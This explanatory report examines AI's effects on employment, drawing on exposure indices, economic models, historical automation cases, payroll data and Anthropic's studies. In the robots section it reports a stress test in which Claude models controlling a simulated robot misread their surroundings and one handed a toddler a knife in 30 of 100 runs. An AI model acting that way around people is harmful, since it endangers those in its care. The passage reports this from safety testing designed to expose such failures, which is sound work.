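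Most of the difference in AI exposure between rich and poor countries comes from jobs at higher risk of automation. Jobs in which AI is more likely to help the worker are spread more evenly, but poor internet access keeps many workers in developing countries from using it. In earlier research on Latin America and the Caribbean, Gmyrek and colleagues found that nearly half the jobs that could benefit from AI were held back by a lack of basic digital technology at work. Clerks and others whose jobs AI could automate usually have internet access, even in low-income countries. A poor country could therefore lose office jobs before it gets much of the productivity gain.

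Such losses would matter more than the small number of jobs suggests. In today's rich countries, clerical work gave many people a route into stable employment and helped women enter the workforce. Gmyrek and colleagues worry that AI could close this route in poorer countries before many people there can take it.

Estimates for poorer countries may also be too high, because most indices assume that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere. Gmyrek and colleagues used skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in developing countries do substantially less nonroutine analysis, even in highly exposed occupations. A chatbot can do less for a bookkeeper who keeps paper ledgers than for one who works on spreadsheets and reports. In *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025) adjusted exposure for the tasks workers do in each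 of 108 countries and also found large differences that a uniform index would miss.

Within Southeast Asia, exposure varies with what each economy sells:

| Country | Share of employment with more than minimal exposure |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 42.2% |
| Philippines | 28.1% |
| Indonesia | 21.7% |
| Viet Nam | 20.8% |
| Thailand | 20.6% |

In Singapore, professionals, managers, executives and technicians make up about 64 percent of employed residents. The Philippines is much poorer, but it has a large industry that runs call centres and does office work for foreign companies. BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026) reported an earlier ILO estimate that 27.2 percent of the country's workforce, or about 12.7 million people, were in exposed jobs. The newer figures place Singapore well ahead, so that headline is out of date. Close to nine in ten jobs in Philippine finance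 and insurance have some exposure, according to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Philippines among ASEAN countries most affected by AI at work, report finds*.

Call centres complicate any national count of jobs lost to AI, because the company that adopts AI and the worker who loses the job may be in different countries. If an American bank automates its customer service, the people laid off could be in Manila, where US employment surveys would not count them and US unemployment insurance would not cover them.

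Exposure is thus concentrated in richer countries, with pockets elsewhere. It probably also varies within countries, because banks, head offices and government departments cluster in cities.

### Physical work and robots

All of these estimates concern software, and someone who lays bricks or changes dressings has little exposure to a language model. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) compared AI exposure with working conditions across 754 US occupations, using 21 measures such as hazards, outdoor work, repetitive motion and lack of discretion. Occupations with worse conditions had lower exposure on both AI indices. After Yu accounted for physical demands, required training and wages, however, the link with language-model exposure was no longer distinguishable from zero, though a weaker link remained with the broader index by Felten and colleagues. For language models, then, the hazards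 themselves may matter less than the physical work that hazardous jobs tend to involve.

Anthropic's study rates what robots can do now, defining them as autonomous physical machines that sense and act. According to the Korean news report *Robots can do 74% of physical work* (Choi, 2026), physical tasks take up 46 percent of US working hours, and robots can do about three-quarters of those tasks, equal to 34 percent of all working hours.

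That figure includes work that robots can do only in favourable settings, which is most of the exposed work. The researchers distinguished places designed around robots, such as assembly lines, from fairly orderly places, such as warehouses, and unpredictable ones, such as roads. Drivers and warehouse workers are highly exposed, but nurses and general repair workers are not, because robots can do little of their work even in tightly controlled settings.

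Workers exposed to robots are more often male, less educated and lower paid, almost the reverse of those exposed to language models, who are mostly educated office workers. About 80 percent of working time is exposed to at least one of the two technologies. The rest is mostly work with people or work that needs physical skills robots lack.

Most of this exposure is theoretical for now because of cost. Anthropic estimates that robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. Packing is one of the few occupations where robots can compete on cost, and they can do 97 percent of its tasks. In welding, a robot with cameras can make the weld, but the welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the result. Automating all of that would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

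If robot prices keep falling by about 3 percent a year, the competitive share will take around 40 years to reach 10 percent. This forecast is very sensitive to the rate of decline. Prices would fall by about 70 percent over those 40 years, but at 10 percent a year the same drop would take only 12 years. Cheaper robots would still need enough dexterity for the work, regulatory approval and customer acceptance.

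Forecasters have a poor record on robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. But general-purpose AI models are now improving quickly at controlling machines. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to a four-legged robot without human help. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the tasks that human teams had managed with the robot, working alone and about 20 times faster than the fastest team.

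An AI model that programs robots quickly can still be unsafe when controlling them around people. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues put newer Claude models in control of a simulated robot, the models often misunderstood their surroundings. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this rate can't be applied to real homes, but such mistakes are a reason to expect robots to spread through warehouses well before they do much of the work in nurseries or hospitals.

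## When automating a task removes a job

If AI lets two people do the work of three, an employer can cut a third of the staff, keep everyone and produce 50% more, or do something in between. Exposure scores can't show which will happen because they don't measure how much more customers would buy if the work got cheaper.

### Cheaper work and more of it

The simplest case needs only a few lines of algebra. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor A, labour is the only cost, and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving. The price then falls to 1/A of its old level. If the demand elasticity is ε, customers buy A^ε times as much. Each worker now produces A times as much, so the number of workers changes by

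A^ε ÷ A = A^(ε − 1)

When two people can do the work of three, A is 1.5 and the price falls by a third:

| Demand elasticity | Change in purchases | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | −18% |
| 1 | +50% | none |
| 2 | +125% | +50% |

Better technology reduces the number of jobs if the elasticity is below 1 and increases it if the elasticity is above 1. In the fictitious letting agencies, software took over 40 percent of the clerks' work, so A was about 1.67, and tenancies rose by a quarter. If fees had fallen in proportion, the elasticity would be about 0.44.

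Real businesses depart from these assumptions, mostly in ways that reduce employment. Labour is rarely the only cost. If wages make up half of a firm's costs and the other half stays the same, an A of 1.5 cuts the price by only 17 percent. At an elasticity of 2, purchases then rise by 44 percent and employment falls by 4 percent, whereas it would rise by 50 percent if labour were the only cost. The elasticity would have to be about 2.2 to keep employment in the occupation unchanged. A firm with little competition might not cut its price at all, in which case purchases don't rise and a third of the jobs are lost.

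Demand also becomes less elastic as people get more of what they want. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, showed in *Automation and Jobs* (2019) that employment in American textiles, steel and car making grew for decades while machines made each worker far more productive, then shrank as productivity kept rising. People who owned one set of clothes bought much more cloth when it became cheap, but further price cuts had little effect on sales once people had full wardrobes.

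The formula also assumes that people produce the extra output. If AI can do the entire job, extra sales require more computing but no more staff, however elastic demand is. Payroll data fit this distinction. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment changes were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work, not in those where it helps workers.

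If surplus workers accept lower pay, the price of the firm's product falls further and the firm sells more. Some people then keep jobs they would otherwise have lost, but they earn less.

An occupation that eventually grows could shrink first, because employers can stop hiring within a month, while customers may take years to respond to a lower price.

### Bottlenecks

A in the formula refers to finished output, which usually rises much less than the speed of any one task. Suppose a team spends 40 percent of its time coding and 60 percent deciding what to build, checking it and releasing it. If AI makes coding ten times faster, a project takes 64 percent as long as before, so A is about 1.56. Even if AI makes coding instantaneous, A is only about 1.67.

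Quality can create a bottleneck too. In a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, a product works only if every step in making it goes right. He called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product takes ten steps and workers get each one right 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of products work. If a machine takes over one step and gets it right 90 percent of the time, only 82 percent work. The failure rate almost doubles, which can easily cost more than the wages saved, so the employer keeps someone on to check the machine. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites an example from science. An AI coding agent's program passed its numerical tests, but the physicist supervising it noticed that one of the calculations made no physical sense.

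Tasks are not always this rigidly linked. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for things that are useless without each other, such as left and right shoes. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate an elasticity of only 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage of software development and human effort at the next. If the two inputs start out equally important and human effort stays fixed, doubling the AI's output would raise finished output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, which Korinek and colleagues assume across all tasks in their scenarios, an unlimited supply would double finished output.

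A step that AI can't yet do becomes a bottleneck, which protects the people who do that step and makes their time more valuable. Colleagues whose steps AI has taken over are less protected unless they can move to the bottleneck, and the protection lasts only until AI can do that step too. Automating the last 10 percent of a job's tasks can therefore affect employment more than going from 50 to 90 percent. Averaging task ratings hides this difference because it gives every step equal weight.

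### Which tasks go

Two occupations can lose the same amount of work to machines with very different results. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compare accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks, who both lost routine work to computers after 1980. Accounting clerks had spent much of their time recording transactions and reconciling bank statements. Computers took over that work and left them with harder tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions that take specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks instead lost the skilled part of their job, checking records and calculating prices, and were left with counting, weighing and stocking.

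Because each worker has to be able to do every task that remains in the job, losing the easy tasks shuts out people who could do only those. The workers who still qualify are scarcer and earn more. Losing the difficult tasks lets more people in, and pay falls. The two occupations moved as this theory predicts:

| Occupation | US jobs, 1980 | US jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
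|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations, using vocabulary to measure expertise so that they didn't have to rely on anyone's opinion of the work. A task description full of words that are rare in ordinary English and belong to one field, such as masonry or ornithology, probably describes specialised work. They then matched official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify lost and new tasks. In occupations that lost inexpert tasks, pay tended to rise and employment to fall, while the opposite tended to happen in occupations that lost expert tasks. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with occupations that lost tasks overall employing fewer people.

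Bookkeeping jobs may instead have declined because businesses already had all the bookkeeping they wanted, so higher productivity meant fewer clerks. Autor and Thompson's model rules this out by assuming a demand elasticity above 1, though they acknowledge that it is plausible. Similarly, the growth of large retailers and warehouses could explain much of the increase in inventory clerk jobs. The pattern across hundreds of occupations is better evidence than these two examples, but it comes from an era when computers followed explicit rules. Language models can also do tasks that take people years of training, so more occupations may now follow the same path as inventory clerks.

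Automation can benefit some workers in an occupation while hurting others. In a 2026 model by Freund and Mann, office workers who specialise in processing information leave exposed occupations and take pay cuts. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers and coordinating work stay and earn more.

### Operators, tellers, radiologists and translators

Telephone operators are the clearest case of a technology that took the whole job, because connecting calls was nearly all they did. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the American telephone network, according to James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross. Operator employment later fell even as the number of calls grew. The economist Walter Williams cited figures showing that phone companies employed about 421,000 operators in 1970 to handle 9.8 billion long-distance calls, and about 78,000 by the early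 2000s to handle ten times as many. By 2023, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted fewer than 10,000 telephone operators.

Bank tellers are often cited as a case where automating a task did not remove the job. Bessen reported in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43 percent more of them in cities. Together, these figures imply that the number of urban tellers fell by only about 7 percent, because new branches offset about four-fifths of the loss. Some of those branches probably had more to do with Congress letting banks expand across state lines in 1994 than with cash machines.

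Teller jobs later fell from well over half a million around 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023, as customers moved to banking on their phones. The cash machine had automated a task within the branch, and expansion could make up for that, but phone banking reduced demand for the branches where tellers worked.

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because he expected AI to replace them. Deena Mousa reported in *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* (2025) that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, and that average pay had reached about $520,000, roughly 48 percent more than in 2015. A study she cites found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work instantly, A would be about 1.56, and at an elasticity of 0.5 the occupation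 would shrink by a fifth. That hasn't happened, mainly because a doctor usually still has to read the scan and take responsibility for the result. Regulators and insurers could relax that requirement, so radiologists' continued employment is better evidence about liability than about what AI can do.

Translation has no such barrier for most text. A tourist can read a machine-translated menu, and a shop can publish a machine-translated product page, without a professional seeing either. Machine translation has therefore led to much more translation but little extra work for translators. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared US regions where people took up Google Translate at different rates, and estimated that the country would have had about 28,000 more translator jobs by 2023 without machine translation. The occupation still grew, with roughly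 75,000 interpreters and translators in 2024, so a simple headcount would miss the shortfall. Much of the remaining written work is correcting machine drafts, which agencies usually pay less for than translating from scratch. Court interpreters are better protected because a mistake can decide a case.

These outcomes are easier to explain afterwards than to predict. In 2005, for example, the number of bank tellers would have seemed to prove that automation and employment can rise together.

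### Software developers

The mechanism is easiest to observe in software, because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. The United States had about 1.7 million software developers in 2024. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the year of adoption could have been using AI privately.

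The effects get smaller with each step from typing code towards a finished product. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone, produced the following multiples of their expected output:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
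| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Job forecasts depend heavily on which row is used. If output is measured in commits, A is 2.8, and an elasticity of 0.5 implies that developer employment falls by 40 percent. If it is measured in releases, A is 1.3, and the same elasticity implies a fall of 12 percent. Releases are closer to what customers buy, so the smaller figure is the better estimate for the tools in the study, which covers 2022 to early 2026. Later agents may do more of the reviewing that currently holds releases back.

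Demand might be another limit. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found a broad increase from mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a larger share of them had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. This evidence does not show that demand for software in general is inelastic. Many consumer apps are already free, so making them cheaper to write can't lower their price, and the marketplaces leave out the software that companies build for themselves or sell to other companies.

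One weakness of the study is that developers chose when to adopt the tools. Someone might adopt an agent just as a busy project begins, and some of the extra code they write would then be due to the project rather than the agent. Demirer and colleagues checked that adopters and the developers they were matched with had followed similar trends before adoption, and found no comparable jump when developers adopted tools that don't use AI. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but their results go out of date quickly. In a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues, AI tools slowed experienced developers down by 19 percent, but those tools are now several generations old.

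### Inside Anthropic and its customers

Anthropic published two recent studies of what employers have done with these gains, and it sells the product whose effects they describe. It has reason to show investors that Claude does a great deal of work and to show the public that Claude doesn't get people fired. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), outside researchers questioned the company's motives in the Guardian when it released the study of its own staff, and the Guardian reported that the company could list on the stock market within weeks. These incentives don't prove that the numbers are wrong, but Anthropic chose what to measure and which results to publish.

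*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour of human work. Engineers made about five times as many commits as they had six months earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). The bottleneck was the same as on GitHub, with agents spending 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond. The median employee spent 20 percent more time in meetings than a year before.

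The researchers also found that 192 engineers who had adopted agents added much more code than 74 who hadn't. A Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), reports that colleagues deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than code people had written. This is some reassurance about quality, although the engineers chose when to adopt agents.

At Anthropic, hiring changed most for junior staff. Since early 2025, the share of juniors among new technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 percent, and their share of all technical staff from 21 to 14 percent. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said they had cut hiring because of AI. But the company had also tripled in size, and Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes that it was hiring more technical staff than before. If its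 technical departments tripled too, they would employ twice as many juniors, even with the smaller share.

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. That may well be true of how people divide work with agents, but Anthropic is a poor guide to total employment, because few companies can expect demand for their product to grow as fast as demand for AI has. An insurer whose staff became equally productive would have far fewer new customers to serve.

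The second study, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), covers more ordinary employers. It draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers and trucking companies. The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the percentages don't apply to American business as a whole. Neely (2026) writes in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two of them described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. One company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent after an agent began checking documents against its approval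 rules.

Among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55 percent raised output and 19 percent cut costs, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026). But higher output at one firm doesn't guarantee that demand has grown enough to preserve jobs across its industry. A law firm that takes on more clients with the same staff may be taking them from a slower rival, which then needs fewer lawyers. Interviews at the firms that adopted AI would show their growth but not the job losses at their rivals.

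Interviews with managers can also understate how much time AI saves. An executive at one company found that employees wouldn't say that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. While workers hide the savings, their employer has no reason to cut jobs. A manager who finds out could ask for more output or leave the next vacancy unfilled.

Contractors were less secure than employees. Nine of the companies had cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that offshore contractors were especially affected, and that the researchers think this may be an early warning for countries that sell business services abroad.

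## Employment across the whole workforce since 2022

National employment totals include the job losses that interviews at growing firms miss. If AI had already left many millions of Americans without work, the totals would show it, and they don't. But a loss of several hundred thousand jobs to AI would barely change them.

### How fast the mix of jobs is changing

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, publishes the best-known analysis of AI's effect on total employment. Its researchers reasoned that if AI were automating work on a large scale, the jobs most exposed to it would make up a shrinking share of employment. They describe their first results, which cover the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*.

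They measured change with a dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the changes in every occupation's share of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs:

D = ½ × Σ |share now − share at the start|

Suppose clerks fall from 20 to 17 percent of workers while nurses rise from 30 to 32 percent and cooks from 50 to 51 percent. The index, D, is half the sum of these changes (3, 2 and 1 percentage points), so D is 3. This means 3 percent of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix. The researchers compared the rise in D since ChatGPT's release with its rise over similar periods when computers and then the internet were spreading through workplaces.

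The mix of jobs has changed slightly faster than in those periods, but this began before ChatGPT existed. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure have barely changed. Unemployed people were also no more likely than before to have come from exposed jobs.

The lab's update of 14 October 2026 reached much the same result. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the update found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

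The historical comparison offers limited reassurance, because computers also changed the mix of jobs slowly at first, yet the United States lost about half a million bookkeeping jobs between 1980 and 2018. The index also doesn't show whether a change comes from a fall in clerical work or a boom in nursing, and it would stay at zero if every occupation shrank by a tenth.

A newer study, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland), contradicts the lab's findings on unemployment. It found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing or leaving jobs any faster.

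Slower job finding can raise unemployment without a single extra layoff. If a share s of workers become unemployed each month and a share f of the unemployed find work, the unemployment rate settles at

s ÷ (s + f)

With a job-separation rate of 1 percent and a job-finding rate of 30 percent, unemployment settles at 3.2 percent. If the job-finding rate drops to 25 percent, unemployment rises to 3.8 percent.

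Both findings could be right, because a moderate rise in unemployment among exposed workers hardly changes the average exposure of all unemployed people. Suppose 7 million people are unemployed and AI could speed up an average of 30 percent of the tasks in their last jobs. If another 200,000 people join them after losing jobs where the figure is 60 percent, the average rises only to 30.8 percent. Graduates who have never worked don't affect the average because they have no last job to score.

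Kaymak's result for young workers is also unsettled. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest recent estimate of job loss comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour-market data, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that funds retraining. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if the pre-pandemic trend had continued (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The founders of RAISE US created it because they expect AI to disrupt work, and its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Boak 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

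To get the figure, the researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend there would now be about 33.4 million such jobs, but there are about 31.9 million. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that growth would otherwise have continued at its old pace. The gap is about 4.5 percent of the predicted total and built up over roughly seven years. If growth after 2019 had slowed by two-thirds of a percentage point a year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would account for the entire gap.

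Part of the gap can be observed without a model. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, an increase of between 3 and 4 percent. If white-collar jobs had grown at the same rate, there would be nearly 2 million more of them. But this comparison has its own weakness, because an ageing population needs more nurses and carers regardless of what happens to office jobs.

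The researchers say that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", which fits what Anthropic's customers said about leaving posts empty. But a company that was short of money or overstaffed for reasons unrelated to AI would also stop hiring before it laid people off, so this pattern doesn't establish that AI is the cause.

One such reason is that many companies hired far too many people in 2021 and 2022. Irwin and Brown note that the researchers themselves mention this, along with higher interest rates. Over-hiring can explain why employment fell back towards its earlier trend, but it doesn't explain as well why employment is now well below that trend, unless the trend was too steep to begin with.

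Interest rates are harder to dismiss as a cause of the decline. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its main rate from near zero to above 5 percent between March 2022 and July 2023, and ChatGPT was released during that period. Software companies and start-ups employ many of the people with the highest exposure scores, and they depend heavily on investors' money, which became scarce. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs before and after late 2022 therefore also means comparing jobs that are more and less sensitive to interest rates. The timing suggests that interest rates started the decline, because white-collar employment began to fall only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganised work around it. AI could still have prolonged the decline.

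Outsourcing would also reduce American office jobs without reducing the total office work people do. Employment in places such as Manila and Bangalore should be rising as American employment falls if outsourcing is the main cause, but weakening along with it if AI is. Some offshore contractors lost work from Anthropic's customers, which is a small piece of evidence that AI is the main cause.

The Burning Glass researchers also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average, while the share across the whole economy was almost unchanged. That average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, so some decline from it would be likely even without AI.

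### Counts by occupation

A federal count of 18 AI-related occupations shows a smaller gap. Employment in them fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. That difference is small for one year, but it would matter if it continued for a decade. The count is likely to lag because the Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its May estimates for each occupation on survey responses from the previous three years. If a company halved its data entry staff in early 2025, much of the data in the May 2025 estimate would predate the cut. The count also ends well before the AI agents of 2026.

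Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, covered more occupations and found no detectable effect on employment, but did find slower wage growth. The two researchers, who work for the investment firm Apollo, followed 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change after 2023 in occupations where people use Claude heavily with the change in the others. This method removes permanent differences between occupations and the effect of any shock, such as a recession, that hits all of them equally in a given year. It doesn't remove shocks that hit the exposed occupations harder, so higher interest rates could produce a false effect here too.

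### The November reports of growing harm

In early November 2026, news sites reported growing signs that AI was hurting employment. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) traces the claim to a *Financial Times* article, which drew on a social media post and what appeared to be an internal bank report.

Eric Basmajian, a financial researcher, calculated in a post that productivity in the three industries that use AI most (information, professional services and finance) had grown by 5.0 percent a year since 2022, up from an earlier trend of 2.2 percent. He said only about 15 percent of jobs seemed to be affected so far.

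Productivity here means output per worker or per hour, so it rises whenever employment falls and output doesn't. If output in these industries grows by 4 percent a year, productivity rises by about 2.2 percent when staff numbers grow by 1.8 percent, and by about 5 percent when they shrink by 1 percent. A company that had hired too many people in 2021 could lay them off without losing output, and its figures would look the same as those of a company that had automated their work. Basmajian's numbers are therefore not separate evidence that AI caused the fall in hiring. The choice of starting point may also exaggerate the trend, because American productivity fell in 2022.

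The bank report, from Goldman Sachs, began circulating the next day. It showed that unemployment had risen more in industries with higher AI exposure, and that the pattern had spread from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative work. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) had reported a few days earlier that the bank saw AI weakening hiring, particularly of younger workers. The industry pattern is more informative than the productivity figures, and it agrees with Kaymak's results for occupations. But there are few industries to compare, and several of the exposed ones also hired heavily during the pandemic. The November reports slightly strengthened the case that AI is slowing hiring in the United States, but by much less than their headlines suggested.

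### Asking employers and workers

A more direct approach is to count the job losses that employers attribute to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. In 2025, employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of 1.2 million announced cuts, or less than 5 percent. US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, so even if they were right about all 55,000, AI accounted for a tiny part of the year's total.

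There are good reasons to doubt the announcements. Executives look more competent to investors when they attribute layoffs to AI than when they admit to having hired too many people. Some companies also cut staff to pay for data centres and chips, in which case AI is in a sense a cause of the layoffs but isn't doing the work of the people who left. Companies may also carry out the announced cuts over several years, partly abroad, or not at all.

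Employers can also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file notice of a mass layoff whether automation, including AI, was a cause. Hardly any said yes in roughly the first year. Companies may be more careful on a government form than in a press release, or they may want to avoid publicity. The number of layoffs that employers attribute to AI therefore depends a good deal on who asks them.

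Workers give a much higher figure than employers. In a YouGov survey of August 2026, about 3 percent of workers said they had lost a job because of AI. In a workforce of about 170 million, that would be about 5 million people. The official survey found only 7.4 million people displaced for any reason between 2023 and 2025. Both figures could be right only if AI caused most of those losses, which is hard to believe, or if the 3 percent includes many freelancers who lost a client, people turned down for a job, or people who lost work in 2026.

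Careless answers could also account for much of the figure. If 1 percent of workers had really lost a job to AI and 2 percent of the others ticked the wrong box, the survey figure would still be about 3 percent. Even careful respondents may not know the answer. An employer that shuts its copywriting department because sales are falling may tell the staff that AI is the reason, and an applicant who never gets an interview cannot know that the employer gave the work to software.

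### What the totals could miss

According to Brookings' account of the Budget Lab's work, the method would detect a large disruption to employment but could miss a small one. The table gives an idea of how large a missed disruption could be. It assumes that about 160 million Americans have jobs and 130 million are of prime working age (25 to 54). The middle column shows how far the dissimilarity index would rise if everyone AI displaced moved to a different occupation. The last column shows how far the prime-age employment rate would fall if all the displaced workers were of prime age and none found other work.

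| Jobs lost to AI | Rise in the dissimilarity index (points) | Fall in the prime-age employment rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 500,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 million | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 8 million | 5.0 | 6.2 |

A loss of 8 million jobs would be obvious in the Budget Lab's index and the prime-age employment rate, but a loss of 500,000 would be easy to overlook because both measures move by a few tenths of a point for many other reasons. Even the whole Burning Glass shortfall would add less than one point to the index, so the Budget Lab's results don't contradict it. The prime-age employment rate held steady in November, which is strong evidence that AI hasn't put millions of people out of work. The rate would miss people who lost office jobs and took worse ones, because they would still count as employed.

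Sampling error adds to the difficulty. The household survey behind most of these studies covers about 60,000 households, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers a monthly change in total employment statistically significant only if it is roughly 600,000 or more. Researchers can reduce the error by averaging over many months, but over a longer period, more events unrelated to AI can also affect employment.

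Comparing employment across occupations can miss modest effects of AI. Edlich and Slok count 5.8 million workers in heavily exposed occupations. If that group consisted of 40 occupations, and employment in a typical one drifted by 8 percent in either direction over the period for reasons unrelated to AI, the average change for the group would have a standard error of 8 ÷ √40, or about 1.3 percent. An effect would have to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 3.5 percent, for researchers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. AI could therefore have eliminated up to 200,000 of these jobs, and a study would still have a fair chance of finding no detectable effect.

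Errors in the exposure scores make small effects even harder to detect. If a score marks some safe jobs as exposed and some exposed jobs as safe, the two groups look more alike than they are, and the estimated effect shrinks towards zero. *AI and Jobs* (2025), a study by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, used five exposure measures to avoid relying on any one. It also argued that "we have all the data we need" to tell whether AI is causing significant job losses. That is reasonable for losses in the millions, but not for losses as small as a tenth of the customer service workforce.

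Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive, which is a better description than "no effect". The review also considers it premature to claim that AI has harmed particular groups. A study that finds no effect is most useful when it also reports how large an effect its data can rule out, as a Danish study of workers' earnings and hours does.

Large losses within a small group can disappear in the workforce average. The Stanford payroll study, for example, found no widespread displacement but a 19 percent employment gap for young workers in exposed jobs (Smith, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, 2026). Larger datasets on job loss would not necessarily capture this gap. California now tracks AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, *California AI-Unemployment Tracker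 (CAIT)*, 2026). These claims cover far more people than a survey can, but people who have never been hired generally can't file them.

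## Young workers and entry-level hiring

Payroll records show how many young people companies employ each month, so they can reveal a fall in hiring that unemployment claims don't reflect. The best-known study of these records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which three Stanford University economists first released in August 2025 and revised in August 2026.

### The 19 percent shortfall

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for more than 26 million workers at American firms. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups (quintiles) using the 2023 exposure ratings. Plumbers and dishwashers are in the least exposed quintile, and software developers are in the most exposed.

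| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed quintile | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed quintiles | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed quintiles | +10% |

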